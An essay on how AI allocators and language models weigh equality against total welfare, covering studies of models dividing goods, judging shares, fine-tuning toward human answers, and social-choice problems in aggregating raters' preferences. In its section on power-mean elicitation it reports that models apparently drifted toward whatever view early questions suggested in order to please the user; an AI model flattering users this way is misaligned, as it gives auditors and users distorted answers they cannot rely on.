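Developers choose what an allocator maximises, and raters influence how general-purpose models answer questions about fairness. If either group thinks like Cornell's MBA students, AI systems could end up with preferences most people don't share, even if nobody intends it.

This would probably matter most for the cost of redistribution, because the students and the public differed most clearly there. Their choices correspond roughly to values of ε. When half of a transfer is lost, the isoelastic function is highest when the winner has 2^(1/ε) times as much as the loser. The students' average Gini of 0.64 implies a ratio of about 4.6 and an ε of about 0.46, while the public's average of 0.37 implies a ratio of about 2.2 and an ε of about 0.9.

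An allocator with the students' ε would take a small amount from someone with 40 to help someone with 10 only if more than 53 percent of it arrived. With the public's ε, 29 percent would be enough. Both allocators would still give each group one glucose monitor, because both values are above the threshold of about 0.42 where the best division changes. But the students' value is only just above it, and a slightly less egalitarian group of developers would give both monitors to the quick responders.

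It is largely unknown whether developers think like this. None of the spectator experiments above sampled people who build or rate AI systems. Developers are often highly paid, but the evidence on income suggests that pay alone is a poor predictor of what they consider fair. Preuss and colleagues warn that elites in Silicon Valley, on Wall Street and in government differ from one another. In a 2019 study, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra found that American technology entrepreneurs mostly favoured redistribution through taxes but were sceptical of government regulation, an unusual combination among wealthy Americans. This was a survey of entrepreneurs about taxes, not a spectator experiment with engineers, but it is a reason not to assume that the technology industry shares the views of business students.

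Raters are even harder to describe as an elite. In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had used about 40 contractors to train an early model to follow instructions. Among the small number who answered a survey about themselves, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. Such a group may view luck quite differently from the company's managers. Raters also follow the company's instructions, so their answers may reflect its views as well as their own.

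Redistribution doesn't always follow the preferences of elites. In a study reported by the University of Zurich, the preferences of the group with the lowest socioeconomic status best predicted the redistribution that countries actually carry out, and those of the middle and top groups added no predictive power. In the United States, by contrast, other researchers have found that policy follows the wishes of the richest tenth more closely than those of average citizens. Poor people can at least vote for governments, but they have no comparable influence over a company that builds an allocator.

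A company could easily check whether its staff and raters differ from the public by giving them the same 6-dollar decisions, including the one in which half of any transfer is lost. If they were less willing to pay for equality, this would not prove them wrong, since they may have thought harder about waste than most people. But the company would know that leaving the setting to its own staff favours one side of a disagreement, and it could ask the people affected before choosing a value.

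## How AI models distribute resources, and whether they can be made to match people

A company that gives its staff and raters 6-dollar decisions can put similar questions to its model. Some allocators, such as SAHELI, don't need this test. SAHELI ranks mothers by a formula that its designers wrote, so anyone who reads the formula can see how much weight it gives to equality, and designers can change that weight. A large language model has no such formula. It learns from human writing and raters' judgements, so researchers can find out how it balances equality against the total only by giving it things to divide. If models already divide things roughly as people do, developers may not need to change them. If not, developers need to know whether instructions or further training can make a model follow the benchmark they choose.

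### Models as planners

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested four models from the first half of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered ten problems 100 times each. The problems came from a questionnaire study that the economists Herreiner and Puppe published in 2007, which provided human answers for comparison. In most of them, the model acted as a planner with no stake in the result. It had to find the fairest way to divide a few goods among two or three people who valued them differently, and it could throw goods away.

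In one problem, three people value four goods as follows.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

Giving D to person 1, A and B to person 2, and C to person 3 leaves everyone with 45. People chose this answer most often. GPT-4o gave it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

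| What persons 1, 2 and 3 get | Total | People who chose it | Models that gave it most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45 and 45 | 135 | 32.6% | none |
| 48, 60 and 52 | 160 | 28.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
| 48, 40 and 52 | 140 | 18.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| 48, 20 and 97 | 165 | 7.9% | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

The equal division was the most popular choice, even though all three people would be better off with 48, 60 and 52. No value of ε can explain choosing 45 each, because the isoelastic function never ranks a division higher when it is worse for everyone, even if ε is so high that only the worst-off person counts. Participants who chose 45 each either wanted equality for its own sake or missed the better division, which takes some searching to find. But in another problem, where participants could give everyone 45 or give the three people 52, 48 and 51, half chose the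 larger, slightly unequal amounts and only 9 percent chose 45 each.

So GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet weren't obviously wrong to differ from people here. Llama 3 70B's usual answer is harder to defend. It has the highest total, but a planner would prefer it to 48, 60 and 52 only with an ε below about 0.18, well under the 0.48 that Layard and Oparina found in Britain.

A problem that included 5 units of money provides clearer evidence against the models. The best way to give each person one good leaves them with 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. Nobody could then gain without someone else losing, and this division is the best one for every ε above about 0.1. Fifty-five percent of people chose it, but GPT-4o chose it 8 times in 100, Gemini 1.5 Pro twice, and the other models never.

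Over all ten problems, people chose the most equal division available 31 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 9 percent for the models. The models were also more likely than people to choose the division with the highest total, especially Llama 3 70B (36 percent, compared with 12 percent for people). These answers came from prompts that asked for the fairest division. When Hosseini and Khanna asked instead for "an allocation", or for the most desirable one, all four models tended to maximise the total. A user who doesn't mention fairness may therefore get a division that implies an ε close to zero.

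### Picking from a menu

Two of the models reversed their choices when they no longer had to work out the divisions. Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five possible divisions for a problem, mostly the answers people gave most often, and asked the models which was fairest. In the problem with four goods, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each picked the equal division, which gave each person 45, more than 80 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still almost never picked equal divisions.

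Khanna (2026), in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, calls this a gap between values and actions, and suggests that models have trouble computing equal divisions. Only one of the 256 ways to hand out or discard the four goods gives all three people the same positive amount. The models tended to give each good in turn to someone who valued it highly, which often maximises the total but rarely makes people equal.

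Results from direct instructions support this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about 5 percent of the time over four problems when instructed to make everyone equally well off, compared with about 95 percent on a similar set when instructed to maximise the total. A model that can write and run a short program could check all 256 divisions instantly, so this weakness may well have disappeared since 2024.

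Giving the models a menu did not make them match people. In the problem where half of people chose 52, 48 and 51, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose 45 for everyone more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent of people. The comparison is imperfect because people had to work out their own answers. On another menu, where every option was unequal, GPT-4o chose 45, 45 and 25 in 89 of 100 attempts, although 48, 45 and 25 was also available and gives one person more and nobody less. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the most unequal option, 92, 45 and 20, 93 times.

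GPT-4o therefore seems much less egalitarian than people when it proposes a division, and perhaps more egalitarian when it only chooses one. Whether developers have the model propose or choose may affect the result as much as any instruction about fairness.

### Models judging their own share

Models may also act for someone who receives a share, for instance in a negotiation. *Fair Like Us?* compared models with 150 people in this role. Each person imagined being one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure. They saw what every item was worth to them and judged ten different shares. The models answered the same questions in the same order.

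In one of the questions, the pirate who is judging values the whole treasure at $241 and gets a jacket and a rum barrel, together worth $58. The same pirate values the other three shares at $17, $73 and $93. A quarter of the treasure would be $60.25, so the share is slightly too small, though almost any extra item would make up the difference. In some versions of the experiment, the question was whether the share was acceptable. In others, it was whether the pirate wanted to swap with someone, and a refusal counted as a sign that the share seemed fair.

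The table shows how often people and two of the models judged a share to be fair. Phi-4-14B is a small Microsoft model from late 2024, and GPT-5.6-Terra, from 2026, is the newest model in the study.

| What the division guarantees each pirate | People | Phi-4-14B | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else's share is worth more to them | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| At least a quarter of the total value | 66% | 64% | 47% |
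| A quarter, if they could add one more item | 48% | 21% | 0.7% |

People were about evenly split on shares like the jacket and the rum barrel, but GPT-5.6-Terra rejected nearly all such shares. Most of the other models were also stricter than people. The exception, DeepSeek-70B, accepted these shares about as often as people did.

The seven main models agreed with individual people between 55 and 67 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a coin toss. Perfect agreement was impossible because people who saw the same question often disagreed. A model that applies one rule very consistently will have trouble matching people who are evenly divided, and the models did best on very small and very large shares, where people mostly agreed with each other. Larger models were no better. Phi-4-14B had the highest agreement, GPT-5.6-Terra reached 61 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, almost 50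 times the size of Phi-4-14B, had the lowest.

Much of the disagreement came from the word "acceptable". People said 73 percent of shares were acceptable, but when asked about swapping, they wanted to keep only 31 percent. The figures for GPT-5.6-Terra were 30 and 26 percent. People apparently accept a share that is good enough even when they would prefer another, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra hardly makes this distinction. If it negotiated for someone, it might turn down deals that the person would have accepted.

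The models were also less likely than people to give anything up. When people knew what the shares were worth to everyone and could agree to a swap that made them worse off and another pirate better off, they did so 17 percent of the time, while only one of the models ever did. However, GPT-5.6-Terra took 85 percent of the opportunities for a swap that benefited both sides, compared with less than half for people.

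### Why models can seem both stricter and less egalitarian

Hosseini and Khanna found that models care less about equality than people do, while *Fair Like Us?* found that models set a higher standard for fairness. These findings are compatible because equality and freedom from envy are different. A division is equal if everyone places the same value on their own share, and free of envy if nobody would rather have someone else's.

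The problem with four goods shows that an equal division can still cause envy. When everyone gets 45, person 1 has D but would prefer A and B, which are worth 52 to her, and person 3 has C but would prefer D, also worth 52. Amounts of 48, 60 and 52 are unequal, but nobody wants to trade. A model that mainly tries to avoid envy will choose the unequal division as a planner, and so appear indifferent to equality. As a pirate, it will object whenever it would prefer someone else's share, and so appear strict. The models' answers fit this description fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed envy-free divisions more often than people did (51 percent against 44 percent), and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every such division.

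A model's answers can also change when it has a stake in the outcome. One of the ten planner problems is nearly identical to the problem with four goods, except that the decision-maker takes the place of person 2. People answered both problems similarly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. As an outsider, it usually gave person 2 a share worth 60. When it played person 2 itself, it kept only 40 in 88 percent of attempts and threw away a good worth 20 to it and almost nothing to anyone else. Having a stake therefore doesn't simply make a model selfish, but tests of models as recipients are still a poor guide to how they will behave as allocators.

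### A score that assumes its own trade-off

A higher score on a fairness test is useful only if the test measures the right thing. Shi and colleagues tested 20 models available in 2025, each of which handed out a long series of tasks to 12 workers. The workers were smaller language models, some much more capable than others, and the researchers treated each task as a job opportunity that benefited whoever got it. Giving every task to the best workers produced more correct answers for the cost, but left the others with nothing to do. The score for each model was:

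score = (1 − Gini) × return

The Gini coefficient here measures inequality in the workers' task counts, and the return is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Shi and colleagues multiplied the two so that an allocator could not score well by pursuing only one goal.

Any such formula depends on a judgment about how much equality is worth. A similar formula for the two glucose monitors, with the total outcome in place of the return, gives 7.5 to the division that leaves the slow group at 1 and the quick group at 12. It gives exactly 8.5 both to a division of 3 and 8 and to one of 5 and 4. A judge using the isoelastic function would be indifferent between those two only at an ε of about 1.8, which is higher than the Treasury's 1.3 and nearly four times the British survey's 0.48. (The comparison with ε is only rough, because the benchmark measures equality in tasks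 and efficiency in correct answers.) Someone with a different ε would want a different formula and might rank the models differently. Since the study did not give people the same job, a high score doesn't show that a model allocates tasks as people would.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 had the highest score of the 20 models, 30.1, and GPT-5-High had the lowest, 18.0. Two very simple rules scored higher than any model. Always giving the next task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5. Choosing among the workers with the best record so far scored 31.2 despite extreme inequality, so an allocator could neglect equality and still score well under the formula. Handing out tasks at random beat 15 of the models.

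Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency. The models created a lot of inequality, but their returns were surprisingly low. GPT-5-High's return was 44, compared with 39 for a rule that put fairness first and 122 for a rule that put efficiency first. A competent utilitarian would have done much better. This is partly because many of the models with the best general reputations relied on each worker's initial ratings and gave too little weight to how the workers actually performed. The models could also see only the three most recent rounds. The results may therefore reveal more about how well models manage a long task than about how much weight they give to equality.

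### Searching for a model's inequality aversion

It would be convenient to measure a model's ε directly and compare it with the public's. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried something close to this with four models: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. They asked about harms, such as those a disaster causes to different groups, and used this formula:

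M = [w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p]^(1/p)

Here s is the harm to each group, w is the group's weight, and p sets the aversion to inequality in harms, roughly as ε does for goods. At p = 1 only the total harm counts, and as p approaches infinity only the worst-off group counts.

Suppose two equally large groups could suffer harms of 10 and 0, or of 6 and 6. A judge with a p of 1 prefers 10 and 0, because the average harm is 5 instead of 6. A judge with a p above about 1.36 prefers 6 and 6. Each answer therefore rules out some values of p, and the next question is chosen to narrow down the rest. The search took about 10 questions on average and never more than 25.

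The search's result depended on where it started, which wouldn't happen if the models had a stable p. When the researchers started at p = 1, all four models ended up close to utilitarian in a disaster relief scenario, and when they started at the other extreme, the models tended to be more egalitarian. Becquey and colleagues think the models may have stuck to whatever view the early questions suggested in order to please the user. They propose asking some random questions first to weaken this effect.

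An auditor who ran only one of these searches would get a precise number that mostly reflected the starting point. Running the search from both ends guards against this and takes little extra work. If the two results are far apart, the model has no single level of inequality aversion, at least for that kind of question. People's answers also depend on the method, as the gap between dials and gambles shows, but a person can look at both answers and say which one she meant.

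### Envy and guilt in models

Other researchers have estimated the envy and guilt parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's model, usually with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tried this method on nine early models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, six of which could calculate the payoffs well enough to take part. In general, these six showed less envy than people and somewhat more guilt, although Llama 2 13B rejected every offer.

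Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Gemma-7B, a small Google model from 2024. They estimated its envy at 0.45 and its guilt at 0.54, and described this as a reversal of the usual human order. Their comparison used early human estimates of envy, between 0.6 and 1.0. Compared with Nunnari and Pozzi's later averages of 0.43 for envy and 0.29 for guilt, Gemma-7B's envy is ordinary and only its guilt is unusually high.

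Even these numbers are doubtful. Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who accepts 1 out of 10 cannot have an envy parameter above 0.125, because at that level the dislike of being 8 behind cancels out the 1 gained. A player with an envy parameter of 0.45 would reject that offer. The guilt estimate comes from Gemma-7B's proposals, which averaged close to half, but a player without any guilt might make the same proposals to avoid rejection.

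Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied three much newer models: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. They gave the models three games with a partner and 15 choice tasks, ten established and five of their own design. They estimated how much weight each model put on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and the environment. Their method allowed for errors and short-sighted planning, to avoid mistaking a careless move for a preference.

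Without special instructions, all three models put close to zero weight on the gap between payoffs. In the choice tasks, they gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, so they favoured a larger total regardless of how it was split. In the games, they put almost all the weight on their own payoff. The choice tasks therefore predicted the models' behaviour in the games poorly, consistently underestimating how much money they would take for themselves.

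Together, these studies suggest that unless someone asks for fairness, models mostly prioritize the total or their own payoff. This is closer to an ε of zero than to any value researchers have measured in the general public. But the recent evidence comes from fairly small models playing against a partner, and the tests of models as planners date from 2024, so these studies are a weak basis for predicting how the most capable current models would divide goods among other people.

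### Giving a model a chosen benchmark

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to tell it what to value. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 sets of instructions, each describing different priorities, and gave them to the models. On their scale, a weight of 1 on the payoff gap means caring only about making it smaller, and −1 means caring only about making it bigger. Models instructed to take these extreme positions had average weights of 0.98 and −0.99 in the games. But when the target weight was −0.5, the average was only −0.27.

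Few people would want an allocator that seeks inequality, so the last result is only a warning, but it matters because every realistic benchmark is moderate. If a developer told a model to use the British survey's ε of 0.48 and the model fell short by the same proportion, its actual ε would be about 0.26, and it would give both glucose monitors to the quick responders instead of one to each group. With the Treasury's 1.3, the same shortfall would produce about 0.7, and the decision wouldn't change. The models also had to interpret descriptions in words, whereas a developer could supply the number and the formula.

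Instructions had less effect in the older studies. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o that it cared about equality, it found the equal division only about 17 percent of the time, and the other models did worse. *Fair Like Us?* told models that they were generous or selfish, but neither description consistently changed how many shares they accepted. Shi and colleagues promised rewards for equal allocations or threatened penalties for unequal ones. Both raised fairness by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered the return, while moral arguments had less effect. Fairness fell when the researchers limited the models to shorter explanations. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score dropped from 0.59 to 0.45 when it could write only one sentence before each decision, so a developer who shortened a model's answers to save money might accidentally make it less egalitarian.

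A developer who wants a model to match the public could tell it what the public chose. Hosseini and Khanna added to their menus the share of people who had given each answer. In two problems, this changed the most common choice of every model except GPT-4o. In the problem where only 9 percent of people had favoured 45 each, GPT-4o became less likely to pick that option, which brought it closer to people. This approach requires human answers to very similar problems, and an allocator will often face new ones.

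*Fair Like Us?* tested whether further training on human answers would teach Phi-4-14B and Gemma 3 to handle new cases, using 1,190 of the human judgements for training and 310 on different questions for testing. It used LoRA, a common method that needs little computing power and trains a small set of additional parameters while leaving the original model unchanged. Phi-4-14B's agreement with people improved when it could see everyone's share and had to say whether its own was acceptable, but only because it answered "yes" every time. This matches most human answers, since people accept most shares, but it doesn't distinguish fair shares from unfair ones. On questions about swapping, Phi-4-14B did not improve and Gemma 3's accuracy fell by more than 40 percent.

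The dataset was small, and the researchers do not conclude that training can never work, but more data alone might not be enough. If 60 percent of people accept a certain share and 40 percent reject it, a model trained to match as many answers as possible will always accept it, however many answers it sees. Developers face the same problem whenever they train a model on conflicting ratings. Khanna reports similar results for decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Training brought models closer to people overall, but they still missed many of the finer distinctions people made. The models were also much less likely than people to say that they couldn't decide.

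Many of these difficulties arise because the model has to decide what is fair and also work out which division achieves it. A developer can separate these tasks. A health ministry could choose an ε, or a floor below which no patient may fall, and write it into an ordinary program that compares the possible divisions. The language model would read patients' records, estimate how much a monitor would help each patient, and explain the program's result. The program would apply an ε of 0.48 exactly every time, and anyone could check it. The model's estimates could still influence the outcome, for example by predicting too little improvement for slow responders, but doctors can compare them with what later happens to the patients.

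A formula won't suit every case. When three siblings ask a chatbot how to divide their parents' furniture, nobody has chosen an ε, so the model has to rely on its instructions and training. A developer should test the model in the form people will use and vary details that shouldn't affect the answer. When Hosseini and Khanna required answers in a fixed format, Gemini 1.5 Pro divided the goods in one problem the same way 99 times out of 100. After they listed the goods in a different order, it gave that division 7 times.

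## Reaching one decision when people disagree

A program that compares possible divisions can apply any value of ε exactly, but someone has to choose the value, and people disagree about it. Suppose three groups of equal size must settle how an AI allocator will divide money between two other people. The first group has an ε of 0, the second 1 and the third 5. Option A gives the two recipients £10 and £40, option B £18 and £24, and option C £15 and £32. The table shows the equally distributed equivalent of each option at each group's ε.

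| Group | A: 10 and 40 | B: 18 and 24 | C: 15 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 23.5 |
| ε = 1 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| ε = 5 | 11.9 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

The first group wants A, the second wants C and the third wants B, so a vote for favourites ends in a three-way tie. A is best when ε is below about 0.44, C is best from there to about 1.9, and B is best above that.

### Median, mean and majority

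The median ε is 1, which picks C. The mean is 2, which picks B, though only just (20.6 against 20.4).

The mean rewards exaggeration, because every report moves it. If the third group's real ε were 4, the mean would be 1.67 and C would win, but the group could get B by claiming 5. The mean also depends on the units in which groups report their aversion. The designers could instead use Okun's leaky bucket and ask what share of a small transfer must reach the receiver for it to be worthwhile when the giver has four times as much. The three groups would answer all of it, a quarter, and about a thousandth. These answers average 42 percent, which corresponds to an ε of 0.63, so C would win.

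The median avoids both problems. The middle answer to the bucket question is a quarter, which again corresponds to an ε of 1. The third group gains nothing by claiming 50, since it is already above the median, and claiming less than 1 would move the median further from what it wants.

Layard and Oparina prefer the median because no majority would want to move away from it. People usually vote on options, though, and the argument then also requires that each pair of options switch order at most once as ε rises. That holds here, because judges switch from A to C at 0.44, from A to B at about 0.83 and from C to B at 1.9, and they never switch back. When the median person's favourite faces any other option, everyone on the median person's side of the switching point votes for it. That side always contains at least half the voters, so the favourite can't lose. In the example, C beats A with the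 votes of the second and third groups, and beats B with the votes of the first and second.

The isoelastic function always meets this condition with two recipients, but it may not with three. For example, one division could give three people 11, 12 and 50, and another could give them 10, 30 and 30. At an ε of 0, the first is better because its total is 73 rather than 70. At 1, the second is better. At 10, the first is better again because its worst-off person has 11 rather than 10. If three equal groups held those values of ε, using the median would select the second division even though two of the three groups prefer the first. A designer can check for this problem before relying on the median by calculating the values of ε at which the better division changes.

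### When people also disagree about luck and merit

A more serious problem arises when people disagree about something other than ε. Suppose that under option A the second recipient gets £40 because she did most of the work, while under B and C a lottery decides who gets the larger share. The first two groups still look only at the amounts, but the third group is now made up of people who dislike large gaps and dislike unearned ones much more. They might rank B first because its gap is small, A second because its large gap is earned, and C last because its large gap is unearned.

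Now A beats C by two groups to one, C beats B, and B beats A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on combining people's feedback, calls this a Condorcet cycle and notes that it can happen even when every individual is consistent. There is no longer a median person, because no single number puts these three groups in order. If a committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option introduced last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

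The survey describes one way to avoid breaking the cycle arbitrarily, called a maximal lottery. It gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or mixture of options beats the lottery when majority margins are averaged. When one option beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. In this cycle every victory is by the same margin, so each option gets a third, which is even-handed but leaves the choice to chance because the votes have not settled it.

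People could instead vote on the two disagreements separately, first on whether to leave earned gaps alone and then on the ε for everything else. Each question would then have its own median. But the combined result may be a position that only a minority holds, like the meritocratic position in the worldwide vote imagined earlier, and then it couldn't be called the majority's view of fairness. That doesn't rule out separate votes, since most voters would still have got their way on each question.

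### Choosing an ε with another ε

Majority rule also ignores how much people care. In the table, the second group values the three options nearly equally, while the third values A at little more than half of B. Perhaps the designers should weigh how satisfied each group is with the result.

If the designers treat the figures in the table as satisfaction and add them up, C scores 63.0, B 61.8 and A 56.9. A designer who is more averse to inequality might prefer B, because it leaves every group at 20 or above, while C leaves the least satisfied group at 17.6. If the designer applies the isoelastic function to the three groups' figures, C wins when the designer's own ε is below about 2.8, and B wins when it is higher. So choosing an ε for the recipients requires an ε for the groups. The designers could ask the groups to choose that one too, but the first two would want a value that selects C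 and the third would want one that selects B. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh the groups' satisfaction with that choice.

This regress is sometimes harmless. Suppose the designers measure satisfaction as a percentage of what each group thinks its own favourite is worth. C then scores 94, 100 and 88, and B scores 84, 95 and 100. C is better at every ε, so nobody needs to choose a value of ε. But someone still has to choose the measure, and a very egalitarian designer would reach different answers under the two measures.

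Changing the voting system doesn't avoid the problem. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) studies systems in which voters rank the options and each rank earns points, and works out which points produce the highest expected welfare when voters' satisfaction is random and no option has an advantage beforehand. These points depend on how averse to inequality the welfare measure is. Suppose there are three options, and a voter's satisfaction with each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. By the paper's formula, if only total satisfaction counts, a second place should earn half as much as a first. At an ε of 1, it should earn two thirds as much. If only the least satisfied voter counts, it should earn the same as a first, so the points only penalise last places.

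These differences can change the winner. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters rank X first, Y second and Z third, and the other 40 rank them in the opposite order. If first place earns one point, second place half a point and third place nothing, X beats Y by 60 points to 50. If second place earns two thirds of a point instead, Y beats X by about 67 to 60.

Something other than a welfare calculation has to stop the regress, and the usual candidate is political equality. Someone who defends one person, one vote because she thinks citizens have equal standing is not trying to maximise satisfaction, so she doesn't need a formula for weighing it. But she must accept that a majority with a mild preference will sometimes outvote a minority with a strong one.

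### What one comparison per rater leaves out

So far the designers have known every group's ε. Language model developers typically know far less, because raters only say which of two answers is better, and the developers often don't record who said what.

Halpern and colleagues give a simple case in which one comparison from each rater is too little information. One response is worth 2 to everybody. Another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but anyone averse to inequality would choose the first. When the raters compare the two responses, they split evenly. If the second response were also worth 2 to everybody, the raters would be indifferent and, if forced to choose, would again split evenly. The data are the same in both cases, so however many raters took part, a more egalitarian developer could not tell whether people disagree about the second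 response or are indifferent.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, each person gives a weight to every feature of an answer, and her satisfaction is the weighted sum. One comparison from each of many people is enough to find the answer with the highest average satisfaction, but it can't reveal how widely satisfaction varies, which any inequality-averse objective depends on.

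Asking each person to make two comparisons can distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. Suppose half the raters in one population love formal answers and half hate them, while raters in another population have no view about formality and answer at random. If each rater gets one question, both populations split evenly. If each gets two similar questions, the divided raters give matching answers nearly every time, whereas the indifferent raters match only half the time. Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. One comparison is also enough if raters say whether their preference is strong, under a somewhat stricter assumption about which questions the developers can ask. Either method takes little extra work, although with two comparisons the developers must record which answers came from the same person.

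*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* may be too optimistic about learning average satisfaction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that nobody can learn it from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 80 percent of raters slightly prefer C to B and choose it 60 percent of the time, while 20 percent strongly prefer B and choose it 90 percent of the time. Each option gets half of the choices. But under the standard statistical model of such choices, average satisfaction is higher with B, because the minority's preference is more than five times as strong. The results differ because *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. This assumption is convenient, but it is also a moral one, like giving everyone one vote.

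Forcing people to choose also makes their disagreement harder to interpret. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether an apparent split reflects lasting differences between people, indifference that the forced choice hides, or both. A "no preference" option would help distinguish the two.

Pairwise comparisons can't reveal some egalitarian views, even when one person answers thousands of them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe two recipients and two equally useful goods. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one good. If asked who should get the first good, she can't say until she knows who will get the second. If she has to answer anyway, she has as much reason to name one recipient as the other, and the same is true for the second good. A program that learns from her answers will treat her as having no preference,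 and may give both goods to the same person.

For SAHELI, asking people which of two mothers a health worker should phone this week has the same weakness unless the question includes how many calls each mother has already had. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and then using those priorities to interpret their choices. They would also let people report that they are torn. In their simulations, this option considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences.

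### Whose ratings survive training

Developers who train a model on raters' comparisons are already using a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard training ranks answers by their Borda score, given enough data and a flexible enough model. An answer's Borda score is how often raters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

In the example with three equal groups, this picks C. If 55 percent of raters instead have an ε of 0 and 45 percent have an ε of 1, the median is 0, and A beats both other options by 55 to 45. But C has the higher Borda score, because it gets 45 percent of the choices against A and all of them against B, an average of 72.5 percent, while A averages 55. Without B, A would have won, so the result depends on including an option that every rater considers worse than C. A model that generates many slightly different versions of B makes this worse, since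 each version raises C's average.

Many developers first simplify their data by recording only the majority's choice in each comparison. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. This puts A back in first place and gives the 45 percent no influence. The same answers from the same raters therefore lead to either C or A, depending on a step that few people outside the company would hear about.

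In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested choices of this kind with real ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to gender-related questions on a five-point scale, for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters who saw the same answer disagreed about 85 percent of the time. Men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven models on the ratings in different ways and had another model score the results.

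| How the researchers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Kept the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Kept one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, less than half the difference made by switching from majority ratings to all ratings. Collapsing the five-point scale to agree or disagree cut the reduction in toxicity from 0.242 to 0.198. When the researchers trained models for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, one common training algorithm reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another by only 0.020.

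Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That may be right, but the benefit of keeping every rating could also come from having more data to learn from, since the strictest method discards most of the answers. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that every group's views were fairly considered. The safer conclusion is that a company can recruit a perfectly representative panel and still lose much of what its members said when it processes their answers. Nobody in this study divided resources, so the size of the effect on an AI that allocates them is unknown.

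### Starting from the effects on people

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose that developers instead decide first what effects on people are acceptable, then derive the training procedure from that decision.

Their method first estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of a decision, using only that person's own choices. It then calculates a model's "impact", which is how much more or less of each feature the model would deliver than random choice, over the questions it will face. To get a person's welfare, the method multiplies her weight for each feature by the model's impact on that feature and adds up the results. Because welfare is a sum of this kind, a computer can find the possible impact with the highest total welfare, within any limits the developers set, and convert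 it back into a single model.

One rule is voting by issue, in which people vote on each question separately. It has been compared to median voting, and there is a proof that nobody can gain by lying. When the three original groups vote on A or C, C or B, and B or A, they choose C.

Another method is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants. It also gives no one a reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary training on anonymous comparisons is equivalent to random dictatorship when raters make no errors and are all equally likely to answer each question. In the example, it produces A, B or C with a chance of one third each. All three groups would be better off with C, although the lottery seems fair to them at first sight. The lottery gives the recipients £14.33 and £32 on average, while C gives them £15 and £32 for certain. The first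 group prefers C because its total is £47, compared with an average of £46.33 for the lottery. The other two groups have even more reason to avoid the lottery, because they strongly dislike the chance of ending up with A.

Randomising makes more sense when a good can't be divided and no compromise exists. If there is one glucose monitor and two patients with equal claims, a coin flip gives each patient a 50% chance of getting it, which no non-random method can do.

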